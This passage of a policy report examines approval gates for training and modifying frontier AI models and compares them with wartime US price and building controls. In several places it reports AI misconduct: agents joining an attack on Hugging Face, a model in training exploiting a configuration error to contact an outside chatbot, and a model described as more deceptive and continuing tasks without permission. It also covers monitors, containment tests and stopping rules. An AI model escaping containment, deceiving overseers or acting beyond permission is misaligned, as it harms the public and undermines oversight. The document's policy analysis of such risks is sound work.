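Sorting changes by their measured effect, as the nuclear rule does, comes closest to what the regulator cares about. But the developer has to test every change before classifying it, and if its tests miss a harmful effect, as OpenAI's did with the GPT-4o update, it may put the change in the lowest class.

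Engineers can sort changes by type before they run any tests, since they know whether they are editing a prompt, retraining a model or connecting a tool. The European list of medicine changes shows that a regulator can write such a scheme in detail. But people can misdescribe their changes, as wartime employers did when they called pay rises promotions, and the same type may include both short prompt edits and harmful ones.

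The best arrangement is probably to sort changes by type first, then move a change into a stricter class if its measured effects warrant it. Connecting a tool to a model might normally need only notice, but it would need approval if it raised the model's success at hacking well above that of the last approved version. Unlisted types of change would also need notice. For everything else, the developer would record what it had changed and why it thought no notice was necessary, as nuclear operators do. Many of its judgements would be wrong, especially at first, but an inspector could find the mistakes and the regulator could correct the list.

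## What the applicant must show, who decides and how fast

Suppose a company needs approval to give a released model another round of reinforcement learning. The original training took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the new run would add 5 × 10²⁵. The table shows what the company might write in its application.

| Part of the application | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the model better at long programming tasks |
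| Planned compute | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about eight weeks on 20,000 H100 chips |
| Expected capabilities | Success at breaking into a simulated company network rises from 20% to about 30% |
| Tests and stopping points | Repeat the break-in test after every tenth of the run, and pause at 35% |
| Security | No live internet access; two people must agree before anyone copies the weights |
| Intended internal use | Fifty engineers may try the unfinished model, but nobody may use it to train other models |
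| Later changes | Up to three more rounds of 10²⁴ FLOP each, if the break-in score stays below 35% |

The entry on internal use matters because a partly trained model may pass its faults on to other models if engineers let it write training data or score another model's answers. The last entry works like the change plans for medical software.

A regulator could also split the application by stage. In an example from Smith, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. The regulator would then check the data centre's security once instead of before every run.

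### A safety case for a model that does not yet exist

Together, the entries should form a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing a model, including training and fine-tuning, and about releasing it.

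Before training, the company can only forecast what the model will do. In the example, it might run two small trials. Suppose a trial with 1% of the planned compute raises the break-in score from 20% to 22%, and one with 10% raises it to 26%. That tenfold increase in compute added 4 points, so the full run, with another tenfold increase, would take the score to about 30%.

That forecast could easily be wrong, because two trials are very little evidence and an ability can improve suddenly. The company therefore also needs a stopping point. Suppose it can show that its safeguards are adequate for a model that scores up to 40%, and that the score never rose by more than 4 points between checks in the trials. To stop in time, it must pause at

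40% − 4% = 36%

or lower. A limit of 35% leaves one point for measurement error. If the score reaches 36% after six-tenths of the run, the company pauses, although its forecast had seemed reasonable when the regulator approved it. Approval before training is thus approval of a plan with limits, and the checks during the run provide much of the evidence.

An applicant can test its containment before the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should not have access to. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring most during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. But these tests use existing models, and the new model may be better at escaping. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend repeating the attacks with partly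 trained versions from the run itself.

Regulators would also need a common measure of expected capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, combined with other tests, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Better reasoning is a large part of what the company in the example wants from its run, so the reviewer would learn little from perplexity.

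### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor.

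The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the main technical steps. Developers should review the training tasks, partly by hand, so that the scoring doesn't reward cheating. They should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if this recognition reaches a set level. The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what the agents did.

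The guidelines also call for several senior leaders to review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for the run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Staff should record dissents, including pre-mortems, in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and try to explain why. Such a record might have given the GPT-4o testers' doubts more weight in 2025.

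The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a prompt edit or a loosened filter on a released model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes them but thinks that even full compliance would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's failed attempt to do something forbidden as an incident. This seems right, because a failed attempt shows what the model was trying to do and gives a useful warning before one succeeds.

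By November OpenAI had made part of this idea compulsory internally. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that gives every research job an identification number and checks it whenever the job requests output from a model. OpenAI requires each job in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. Unlike most legal proposals, this requirement covers an engineer's unannounced experiment as well as a scheduled run. But a reviewer will learn little about a job from the link if one safety case can cover thousands of different jobs.

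### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its runs

OpenAI wrote the guidelines after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. A gate at release could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during testing.

OpenAI immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. According to its August account, it restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume. On 7 August it also determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had promised adequate safeguards during development for models at that level, but only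 before deployment for models at the "High" level below it. "Critical" refers to new ways of causing severe harm, which the *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Meanwhile, it did smaller runs to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

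Despite the new requirements, a model in training exploited a configuration error in September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A monitoring model detected this, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. A reviewer approving the August restart on the evidence then available might have missed the error, so monitoring during the run mattered more than the paperwork beforehand.

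OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Mowshowitz, the company's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and continued tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI planned to train further models from the same base, so a regulator who had refused the release would still have needed to decide separately about that training.

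### Who can stop a run inside a company

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, those who should hold a veto before a run include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. During a run, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

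More senior bodies act less directly. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, but under the 2025 framework the company's leadership makes the final decision. A four-person board committee can demand delays to releases, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave the committee more influence in 2025. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever used its power, so outsiders can't judge how strict it is.

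METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early company policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were insufficient. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause. Under the new policy, the company would not stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks at a later date, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. InfoCom attributes the decision to the company and names no official or committee.

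OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to avoid a meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm. Both companies slowed down in 2026 although their policies allowed them to continue. Because they did so voluntarily, they were also free to resume whenever they chose.

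### Who should decide

The best argument for letting the company decide is that its staff know the model and can act within minutes. But the company also bears the commercial cost of stopping, while much of the risk of continuing falls on other people. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause and complained that it can't tell whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

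An industry body could remove some of that uncertainty by setting the same standard for everyone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form one by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its members would have technical knowledge that governments often lack. But they would be writing rules for their future competitors, and an agreement among rivals to slow down may break antitrust law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in September that companies could start giving the public assurances without waiting for an antitrust exemption (Mediafax, *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*).

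Licensed private assessors could hire specialists at market salaries, and several firms could work at once when applications piled up. But a company might choose the most lenient assessor, and published reports might omit important evidence. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups, including Apollo Research. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning the assessor and receiving the full report.

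A regulator has legal power over companies that refuse to cooperate, and voters can hold the government responsible for its decisions. A regulator's main weakness is a lack of expertise. Smith points out that most machine learning specialists work in industry and universities. He suggests giving the job to the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls and model testing; the Energy Department, which has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets; or a new agency. Any of them could also make decisions for political reasons, which critics of the unpublished American framework already fear.

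Only an international body could stop a company from avoiding refusal in one country by training in another. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards partly because of such collective problems. But common standards are easier to agree on than a common veto. Countries that regard AI as vital to their security may be unwilling to show a foreign official their training plans, let alone wait for permission.

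Splitting the work among several parties looks more practical than giving it all to one. Private assessors could examine the evidence, a national regulator could decide on approval, and the company would keep the power to stop a run at any time. International standards could come later and make it easier for countries to trust each other's approvals.

### The length of a review

Suppose a company produces 12 updates a year, each after 30 days of work, and each update needs a 30-day review. If the company waits for every decision before starting the next update, the year's programme takes

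12 × (30 + 30) = 720 days

If it starts the next update while the regulator reviews the last one, the programme takes

12 × 30 + 30 = 390 days

The company still completes an update every 30 days, and customers get each one 30 days late. Parallel review removes most of the delay, but the company has to build on versions that the regulator may refuse. If the regulator refuses the fifth update, the company may lose the month it has spent on the sixth. With a 90-day review, it could lose three months of work.

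Parallel review is harder before training, because the forecast for one run depends on the results of the last. On the other hand, companies plan their largest runs months ahead, and a review can take place while engineers prepare the data and chips. The regulator also needs enough staff. Five companies with 12 updates each would file 60 applications a year, so on average it would have about

60 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 5

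under review at once. An office that could handle only one at a time would finish 12 a year and leave 48 waiting.

An approval gate needs a default outcome for missed deadlines. Under a strict gate, a company can't proceed until it gets an answer, so a slow office can stop it without giving a reason. If the company may proceed once the deadline passes, the gate becomes notice with a waiting period, and an understaffed office may let a dangerous run through without reading the application. Internally, OpenAI treats silence as a refusal. Control Room refuses all requests if the system itself fails, and the guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, however, treats the government's silence as approval. These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because an unanswered application could delay a company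 by months, compared with hours for an unanswered alarm.

The default when the regulator does not reply could therefore depend on the danger. A large run or a model that may have crossed a dangerous threshold should need explicit approval, and the regulator should have to explain any extension in writing. Changes in the middle class could count as approved if the regulator has not replied within 30 days, as some changes to European medicines do.

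Emergencies require much faster decisions. No outside office could match OpenAI's 30-minute limit, so a company must be free to pause a run, withdraw a model or restore an approved version without asking. The law could require approval for the restart instead. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to restart its own large run. Under such a rule, it would have had to show a regulator what it had fixed, and the regulator would have needed a deadline of days rather than weeks.

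Approvals should also expire, so that a developer can't save them up as companies did under the price controls of the 1970s. The approval in the example might lapse if the run hasn't begun within 90 days, or as soon as a test result contradicts the forecast.

A company should be able to appeal a refusal, preferably to technical experts first and then to a court. The run would have to wait during the appeal, so a slow one would be of little use. An applicant will challenge a wrong refusal, but there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the standing to challenge a wrong approval. The regulator could partly make up for this by having a second team recheck a sample of approvals.

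### Innovation and incumbents

The innovation objection is that gates delay useful products and hold up many runs that would have been harmless. OpenAI's August account supports the first point. It reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model output it monitors. These are the company's own assessments, and it chose the measures itself. A regulator that knows less about the work might impose heavier burdens and achieve less safety.

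A partial reply is that a common gate can make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. A careful company loses ground if it pauses alone, but not if it pauses under a rule that binds everyone. OpenAI makes this argument for common standards. It weakens the claim that safety requirements must always favour reckless companies, though it doesn't help a patient who waits longer for a medical discovery.

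Smith's concern that heavy rules would protect large companies from competition is partly about fixed costs, which weigh more on small projects. Suppose a safety case costs $1 million to prepare. The run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier in this report took about 10 million chip-hours, which would cost $20 million at an assumed $2 an hour, so the safety case would add 5%. For a small firm fine-tuning an existing model for $200,000, the safety case would cost five times as much as the training.

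A threshold that exempts small runs would remove most of this burden, but it would miss some cheap but dangerous changes. The regulator could also publish example safety cases and pay for small applicants' assessments. Large companies would still have an advantage because they can afford lawyers and may know the officials. A standards body run by three of the largest developers could increase that advantage.

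### American constitutional limits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that approval gates on training, publishing weights and API access can be lawful in the United States if the government designs them carefully. Mark and Scher both favour restrictions on dangerous models, and Aaron Scher also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may cover some parts of an AI system. Mark and Scher rely heavily on a 1990s case about encryption software. As they read it, code that people use to exchange ideas can count as speech, but compiled code that only instructs a machine does not. They compare model weights to compiled code, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. Training algorithms are probably protected, since engineers write, read and debate them. The encryption case isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has not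 settled the question.

By this reasoning, system prompts are an intermediate case, because people write them in ordinary language but use them to instruct a machine. A company might therefore have a stronger free-speech argument against a gate on prompt edits than against one on retraining.

Mark and Scher also think that text people produce with a model probably counts as their own speech, but they expect courts to allow a requirement that models be approved as an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing procedure that gives applicants enough legal safeguards. A ban on researchers publishing their methods would be much harder to defend, because courts presume such a ban unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A domestic law that copied the research restrictions in MIRI's treaty could face this presumption if it covered publication.

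Congress would have to create the gate. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's power over matters of great economic and political importance. An agency that based a permanent gate on old export-control powers would run a considerable risk of having it struck down. Congress could delegate the details, but Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. The statute could reduce this problem by letting the agency adjust a compute threshold within stated limits.

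The last constraint is due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher consider the risk small, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If approval gave the company in the example a right to finish its eight-week run, the regulator might have to offer it a hearing before stopping the run in week five. If the approval covered training only while the break-in score stayed below 35%, the company would have no right to continue once the score reached 35%.

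## How wartime price and building controls were evaded and enforced

A regulator can ask applicants for the right evidence and still fail if companies find easy ways to avoid the gate. During the Second World War, many Americans had strong reasons to evade two sets of controls. The Office of Price Administration (OPA) set maximum prices for most goods, and the War Production Board (WPB) limited building and allocated scarce metals. OPA had the harder job, because a shopkeeper could charge more without changing the price on the label, while a factory owner could hardly add a wing without materials, workers and a visible site.

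### Ceilings based on each seller's past prices

Before the United States entered the war, the Office of Price Administration (OPA) mostly asked businesses to hold prices down. According to *Fighting Inflation*, a chapter of the federal Budget Bureau's history of the war, the prices of 28 basic commodities still rose by almost a quarter between September 1939 and December 1941. OPA couldn't punish companies that refused, so those that cooperated were at a disadvantage.

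Congress gave OPA legal powers in January 1942. Officials had planned to control goods one at a time, as their prices rose, but buyers can often switch between similar goods. For this reason, OPA had needed to cap nearly all fats and oils at once in December 1941. The financier Bernard Baruch wanted a single ceiling on every price, rent and wage, which would leave nothing uncontrolled to switch to.

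OPA moved closer to Baruch's approach in April 1942 with the General Maximum Price Regulation, though the Oregon Secretary of State's *Holding the Line on Inflation* describes its success as limited. The regulation capped most prices at the highest each seller had charged in March 1942, so one grocer might lawfully charge 20 cents for a can of peas while another across the street charged 23. A customer who paid 23 cents couldn't tell whether the grocer had broken the rule without seeing his March records.

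A freeze this broad needed many exceptions. The contents list of one August issue of the Federal Register (1942), the government's daily record of its rules, includes special treatment for services and for sales to the government, separate regulations for goods such as Douglas fir lumber, and price adjustments for two companies. At first, OPA also had only weak powers over farm prices, because farm organisations had lobbied Congress against them. A grocer whose costs rose while his prices stayed frozen had to absorb the difference or find a hidden way to pass it on.

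### Raising a price without changing it

Suppose a shop sells a shirt with a ceiling of $2.00. The owner could get more for it in several ways:

| Method | What changes | Effective price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer quality | The shirt lasts 40 washes instead of 50, so each wash costs 5 cents instead of 4 | 25% |
| Dropped discount | A regular customer who used to pay $1.90 now pays $2.00 | About 5% |
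| Tied sale | The customer must also buy a 50-cent necktie he doesn't want | 25% |
| New product name | The maker alters the collar and sells a "new" shirt for $2.40 | 20% |

The shirt still costs $2.00 in the first three cases, so an inspector who looked only at the price tag would find nothing wrong. He would need one of the old shirts to prove that quality had fallen. To prove a tied sale, he would need a customer willing to complain, and a customer who wanted a scarce shirt might prefer to keep the shop's goodwill. In the fourth case the new shirt had no price in March, so officials would have to decide whether it was really new.

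*Rationing Article* (2016) quotes the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, who found signs of deteriorating quality and similar evasion even in fuel oil, coal and gasoline, and took this as evidence that evasion was ubiquitous. These products are fairly uniform, so if sellers could debase them, they could presumably debase clothes and furniture more easily. But Rockoff warned that black markets leave poor statistical records and that any estimate of their size has a wide margin of error.

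### Grades, posted prices and product lines

A price ceiling is easier to check if it applies to a defined grade. In February 1943 OPA let suppliers of ships' coal from two mining districts add up to 25 cents a ton to their maximum price for high-volatile coal and up to 40 cents for low-volatile coal, as the Federal Register (1943) records. A laboratory can measure how much of a coal sample turns to gas when heated. But the rule also gave a dishonest supplier a reason to describe high-volatile coal as low-volatile. On 10,000 tons, the false description would be worth

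10,000 × ($0.40 − $0.25) = $1,500

Posting one price in dollars and cents for every seller would help customers most, since they could compare the shop's price with the official list. In the same issue, OPA raised the maximum retail price for a fold of one size of crepe paper from 4 cents to 5, in its fifteenth amendment to a single regulation on paper products. Such prices took a lot of work, because OPA had to set them article by article and revise them as costs changed. The Office of Price Administration's *Coordination Service* contained digests of how officials interpreted the price rules, with loose pages that OPA planned to replace periodically. Staff, sellers and inspectors all had to keep up with the changes.

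Officials could also forbid tied sales and other indirect increases, but an inspector who saw only the invoice for the shirt would not know about the necktie. New product lines were easier to check for. From March 1943, under a WPB order to conserve materials, a shoe manufacturer needed permission to make any line of civilian shoes that it hadn't made in the second half of 1942. It also couldn't make more pairs in any line than it had in those six months, and for house slippers the limit was 75% of that number. The WPB defined a line by type, such as men's work shoes, and by price range, with the highest price in a range no more than 10% above the lowest.

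A company that had made only work shoes at $3.00 to $3.30 therefore couldn't rename them and start a $5.00 line, but it could replace a line with a cheaper one of the same type without asking. The WPB required approval mainly for changes that would raise what customers paid. Manufacturers needed production records for the earlier period, and a company with a useful new design had to wait for permission. The order did little to stop manufacturers from lowering quality while keeping the price the same, for example by putting thinner soles on a $3.00 shoe.

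The hold-the-line order of April 1943, which tightened wage control, also made further price rises harder to obtain. From May 1943 to August 1945, consumer prices rose by slightly over 3% and wholesale prices by less than 2%, according to the Office of Price Administration (1946). Consumer prices had risen 31% in all since the last month of peace in 1939, so the rise before May 1943 was about

1.31 ÷ 1.03 − 1 ≈ 27%

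The official record therefore improved greatly once the tighter policy began. OPA also noted that consumer prices had risen 62% by the end of the First World War. It published these figures while the government was asking Congress to renew price control. OPA gave part of the credit to rationing and to controls on wages and production, but the figures don't separate the effects of these measures from those of price control.

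### What the official price index could miss

A shopkeeper who charged more than the legal price had a good reason not to tell a government price collector. Even if he answered honestly, his listed price might not show that he had stopped giving discounts or that his shirts wore out sooner. A price index also leaves out the time people spend looking for goods that shops no longer have.

These omissions could change the picture considerably. Suppose listed prices rose 3% while the average quality of goods fell 5%. The cost of buying the original quality would have risen by

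1.03 ÷ 0.95 − 1 ≈ 8.4%

Workers would also have been worse off than official figures suggested, because their wages bought less.

Hidden increases can distort the index in the other direction when controls end. Take the 14.2% rise in official consumer prices as controls collapsed between June and November 1946. If customers had already been paying 5% more than the index showed in June, and that gap had disappeared by November, the true rise would have been only

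1.142 ÷ 1.05 − 1 ≈ 8.8%

The 5% in these examples is invented. The direction of the error is more certain, because sellers under a price ceiling had many reasons to hide an increase and few to exaggerate one.

Official figures are also a poor guide to how prices changed just before controls lapsed. According to OPA's *Eighteenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended June 30, 1946*, wholesale prices rose nearly nine times as fast per month in that quarter as in the previous 34 months. Some of the increase was real, because people were buying goods in expectation of higher prices, but some sellers may have begun charging openly what they had charged secretly.

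Rockoff nevertheless concluded in *Drastic Measures* (1984) that a modern state has the power to control prices. This is consistent with his view that evasion was ubiquitous, because many sellers can cheat a little while prices stay well below what they would charge without a ceiling.

### Investigators and penalties

*Rationing Article* reports that OPA had between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at different times, along with 500 to 1,000 lawyers and many thousands of part-time volunteers. This force was much larger than the wartime wage board's, but it still missed many violations.

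As with the wage board's cases, the number of violations inspectors find can't show how many sellers obeyed unless the inspectors choose shops at random. Suppose they visit 1,000 shops after receiving complaints and find violations in 600. This doesn't mean that 60% of all shops overcharge, because shops that draw complaints are more likely to be overcharging. The inspectors may also have missed reductions in quality at the other 400.

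The Office of Price Administration could sue for up to three times an overcharge. In *Bowles v. Joseph Denunzio Fruit Co* (1944), heard in the federal district court for western Kentucky, it sought $30,294.63, three times an alleged overcharge of $10,098.21. The court in *Porter v. Megow* (1946) explained that a seller owed only the overcharge itself if it could show that the violation was neither deliberate nor the result of poor precautions. Otherwise, the judge could set damages anywhere from one to three times the overcharge. Companies therefore had a reason to train their staff and keep records, which would help them in court if a clerk made a mistake.

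Triple damages deter a seller who cares only about money if he expects to get caught at least a third of the time. With a one-in-ten chance of paying, a seller who overcharged by $10,000 would expect to lose

0.1 × 3 × $10,000 = $3,000

He would still expect to come out $7,000 ahead.

The threat of prison made evasion less attractive. A court sentenced Benjamin Rottenberg to six months in prison and fined him for selling wholesale cuts of beef above the legal price, according to the government's *Memorandum for the United States*. He challenged the charges on legal grounds but offered no evidence against them.

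### Permission to build

On 9 April 1942, the WPB issued Conservation Order L-41, which forbade people to begin most construction without the board's permission. The order exempted construction for the armed forces and mining, and small jobs below set cost limits (Federal Register, 1942). Repairs to keep a building in sound condition needed no permission, whatever they cost.

The WPB tightened the limits that September, cutting the $5,000 limit to $200. *Civilian Construction Cut by WPB* reports that large quantities of material had been going into small shops, restaurants and bars under the $5,000 limit. The table compares the original limits with those of February 1943.

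| Type of building | April 1942 | February 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| House | $500 | $200 |
| Block of six or more flats | $500 | $1,000 |
| Farm building | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Small group of shops or restaurants | $5,000 | $200 |
| Factory with at least 10,000 square feet of production space, for most essential goods | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Factory with less space | $5,000 | $200 |

Regulators often exempt small firms to save work, as the price controls of 1971–74 did. The War Production Board instead set the lowest limits on what small firms could spend without permission, because together they used so much material. This meant it had to expect applications from anyone who wanted to spend $200 on a barber's shop. At first it granted permission only in Washington, which kept its decisions consistent but must have made applicants wait longer.

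### Adding up the work on one site

An owner could try to avoid the limit by dividing a job into smaller ones. Under L-41, separate or successive jobs on the same project could not add up to more than the limit in "any continuous twelve month period". In *More Questions and Answers on Conservation Order L-41*, a WPB official applied this rule to a farmer who wanted to build a $900 horse barn and a $600 hog house. The total was

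$900 + $600 = $1,500

A farmer's two buildings each cost less than the $1,000 farm limit, but the War Production Board (WPB) treated them as one agricultural project, so the farmer needed permission to build both. The 1943 version of the rule defined a project as all structures close together that served a single general use, and it prohibited dividing one structure into several projects.

The twelve months could begin on any date. Suppose the owner of a large factory spent $3,000 on building work in January and $1,500 in August. If he wanted to spend another $2,000 in December, the total would be $6,500 and he would need permission. If he waited until February, the January work would no longer count and the total would be $3,500. Under a calendar-year limit, an owner could have spent $4,900 in December and another $4,900 in January. L-41 prevented that, although an owner could still make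 a separate $4,900 alteration every year.

Owners could also try to understate the cost. By 1943 the WPB counted the price of materials and labour or their value, whichever was higher, so buying timber cheaply from a friend didn't help. In 1942 a farmer could leave out the free labour of neighbours who helped raise a barn, but the 1943 text excluded from the cost only unpaid work by the owner or tenant and family members living with him.

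Other questions concerned how to classify a job. *WPB Issues Interpretations of Construction Control Order* gives the example of a building with a store on the ground floor and two floors of flats above. The WPB classed it by its main use, so the $500 residential limit applied rather than the $5,000 commercial limit. The 1943 order also dealt with owners who described an extension as a repair. If any part of a job was construction, the whole job counted as construction. Even new roofing counted if the old roof didn't need repair.

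The rules still left some room for large jobs. Work that the WPB had approved did not count towards the total, so an owner with permission for a $6,000 addition could spend up to $5,000 more without further permission. Materials reused from the owner's own buildings and the labour to install them did not count either. An owner who valued his partitions at $10,000 needed no permission if new materials and their installation made up only $4,000 of that.

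After a fire or flood, an owner could immediately do the minimum work needed to make a building safe. Owners of some industrial buildings essential to the war or public safety could also begin rebuilding before approval. They had to telegraph the War Production Board (WPB) within five days of the damage and file a full application within two weeks of the telegram. The WPB could then stop the work or require changes. Having to explain the cause, need and cost so soon would have made it difficult to pass off an ordinary extension as an emergency.

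L-41 also applied to suppliers. A lumber dealer broke the order if he delivered materials that he knew, or had "reason to believe", a builder would use illegally. When one dealer asked the WPB what he could do if he refused such a sale and a competitor made it, the WPB invited him to report the violation. A dealer who had lost a sale by obeying L-41 had more reason to complain than a customer who had willingly paid extra for beef.

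The WPB could also cut off a violator's materials, and deliberate violators risked a fine or prison. These are good reasons to expect better compliance than with price control, but they don't show how many people built without permission. The heavy spending on small shops in 1942 shows only that people made full use of the exemptions.

At the end of the war, L-41 still limited new houses to $8,000. Time reported that OPA was fighting to keep that limit or raise it to no more than $12,000, although the WPB had promised to drop the order. OPA had no control over house prices, so it probably wanted to use the building limit to hold them down.

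### From judging uses to counting metal

Many of the WPB's early rules controlled particular uses of a material. On the day it issued L-41, the WPB banned most deliveries of new copper insect screens, except those for the armed forces or certain government bodies. The same issue of the Federal Register contains maximum measurements for women's clothes, including a three-inch hem for nurses' uniforms and a two-inch hem for maids' uniforms. A 1943 rule on metal cans limited the water in maple syrup to 36% so that officials could tell which syrup qualified for a can. To enforce such rules fully, inspectors would have had to measure hems and test syrup.

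From mid-1941 the government also used priorities, which put urgent orders ahead in the queue but did not guarantee supply. Officials could give high priority to orders for 1,500 tons of steel when mills could supply only 1,000. The power to allocate materials became law in March 1942, according to the Navy Department Library.

The WPB announced the Controlled Materials Plan in late 1942 and phased it in during 1943. Under the plan, the WPB divided the available supply of steel, copper and aluminium among a small number of government agencies, such as the Army and Navy. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of their allotments to their own suppliers.

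Suppose mills could produce 1,000 tons of steel and the War Production Board gave the Army 600 tons. The Army might allot 200 tons to a tank maker, which could pass 50 tons to the company that built its engines. The tank maker could then order only 150 tons for itself. If the mills shipped 1,040 tons in all, an inspector could see from their books that 40 tons had gone out without an allotment. He wouldn't need to visit the tank factory or decide whether a tank mattered more than a bridge.

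Allotting steel made enforcement easier because a few large mills produced the metal and many thousands of companies used it. A company without an allotment couldn't lawfully get new steel, so officials could prevent many violations by checking orders at the mills. But they couldn't tell from the mills' books whether a tank maker had used five tons to make garden gates, or how much metal companies already had in stock. The WPB therefore still needed rules about how materials were used. One of its officials described L-41 as aimed particularly at builders who already had their materials and needed no priority to get them.

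### What helped compliance and what hurt it

The controls differed most in what an inspector had to compare.

| Control | What an inspector compared | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's March 1942 price | The current price with the seller's old records | Poorer quality or a tied sale |
| One price in dollars for a stated grade | The price and grade with a public list | A false grade or a secret extra payment |
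| Limits on shoe lines | Current production with records from six earlier months | Cheaper materials in the same line |
| L-41 | Twelve months of work on a site with a cost limit | A low estimate or a false repair |
| Controlled Materials Plan | Metal shipments with allotments | A different use of the metal after delivery |

Controlling physical inputs helped enforcement because a builder could call a barn something else but still needed timber to build it. Records helped if someone else kept a matching set. An inspector could compare a mill's shipments with its customers' allotments, for example. A shop's own record of its March prices was weaker evidence because the owner kept it and had a reason to alter it. More inspectors would have helped OPA, but they could not easily have compared current goods with ones that no longer existed.

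Public support also helped, and OPA's many volunteers suggest that it was considerable. But *Fighting Inflation* observes that people wanted the government to hold down living costs without realising how much income they would have to give up. By late 1945 OPA was warning that people who expected controls to end were hoarding goods and withholding them from sale. This worsened shortages and increased the rewards for evasion. A regulator can lose cooperation this way even while its legal powers stay the same.

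An approval gate for AI would be easiest to enforce on large training runs, which resemble steel and building work because they depend on physical materials, in this case chips. A regulator could compare a developer's records with those of its cloud provider, and count connected runs together over a rolling twelve months. Cloud providers could also be required to refuse work they had reason to think was unlawful, as lumber dealers were under L-41. A loosened filter or an edited prompt is more like a hidden price rise. To detect one, the regulator would need a preserved copy of the approved version. Price inspectors often had no equivalent sample of the old goods.

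## Finding and penalising unapproved changes to AI systems

An enforcer would have good outside evidence about the largest training runs, but would depend on a company's own records and staff to learn about most informal changes. For example, an edited prompt leaves at most a line in an internal log.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of checking compute limits into three tasks: stopping anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips into monitored buildings, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall.

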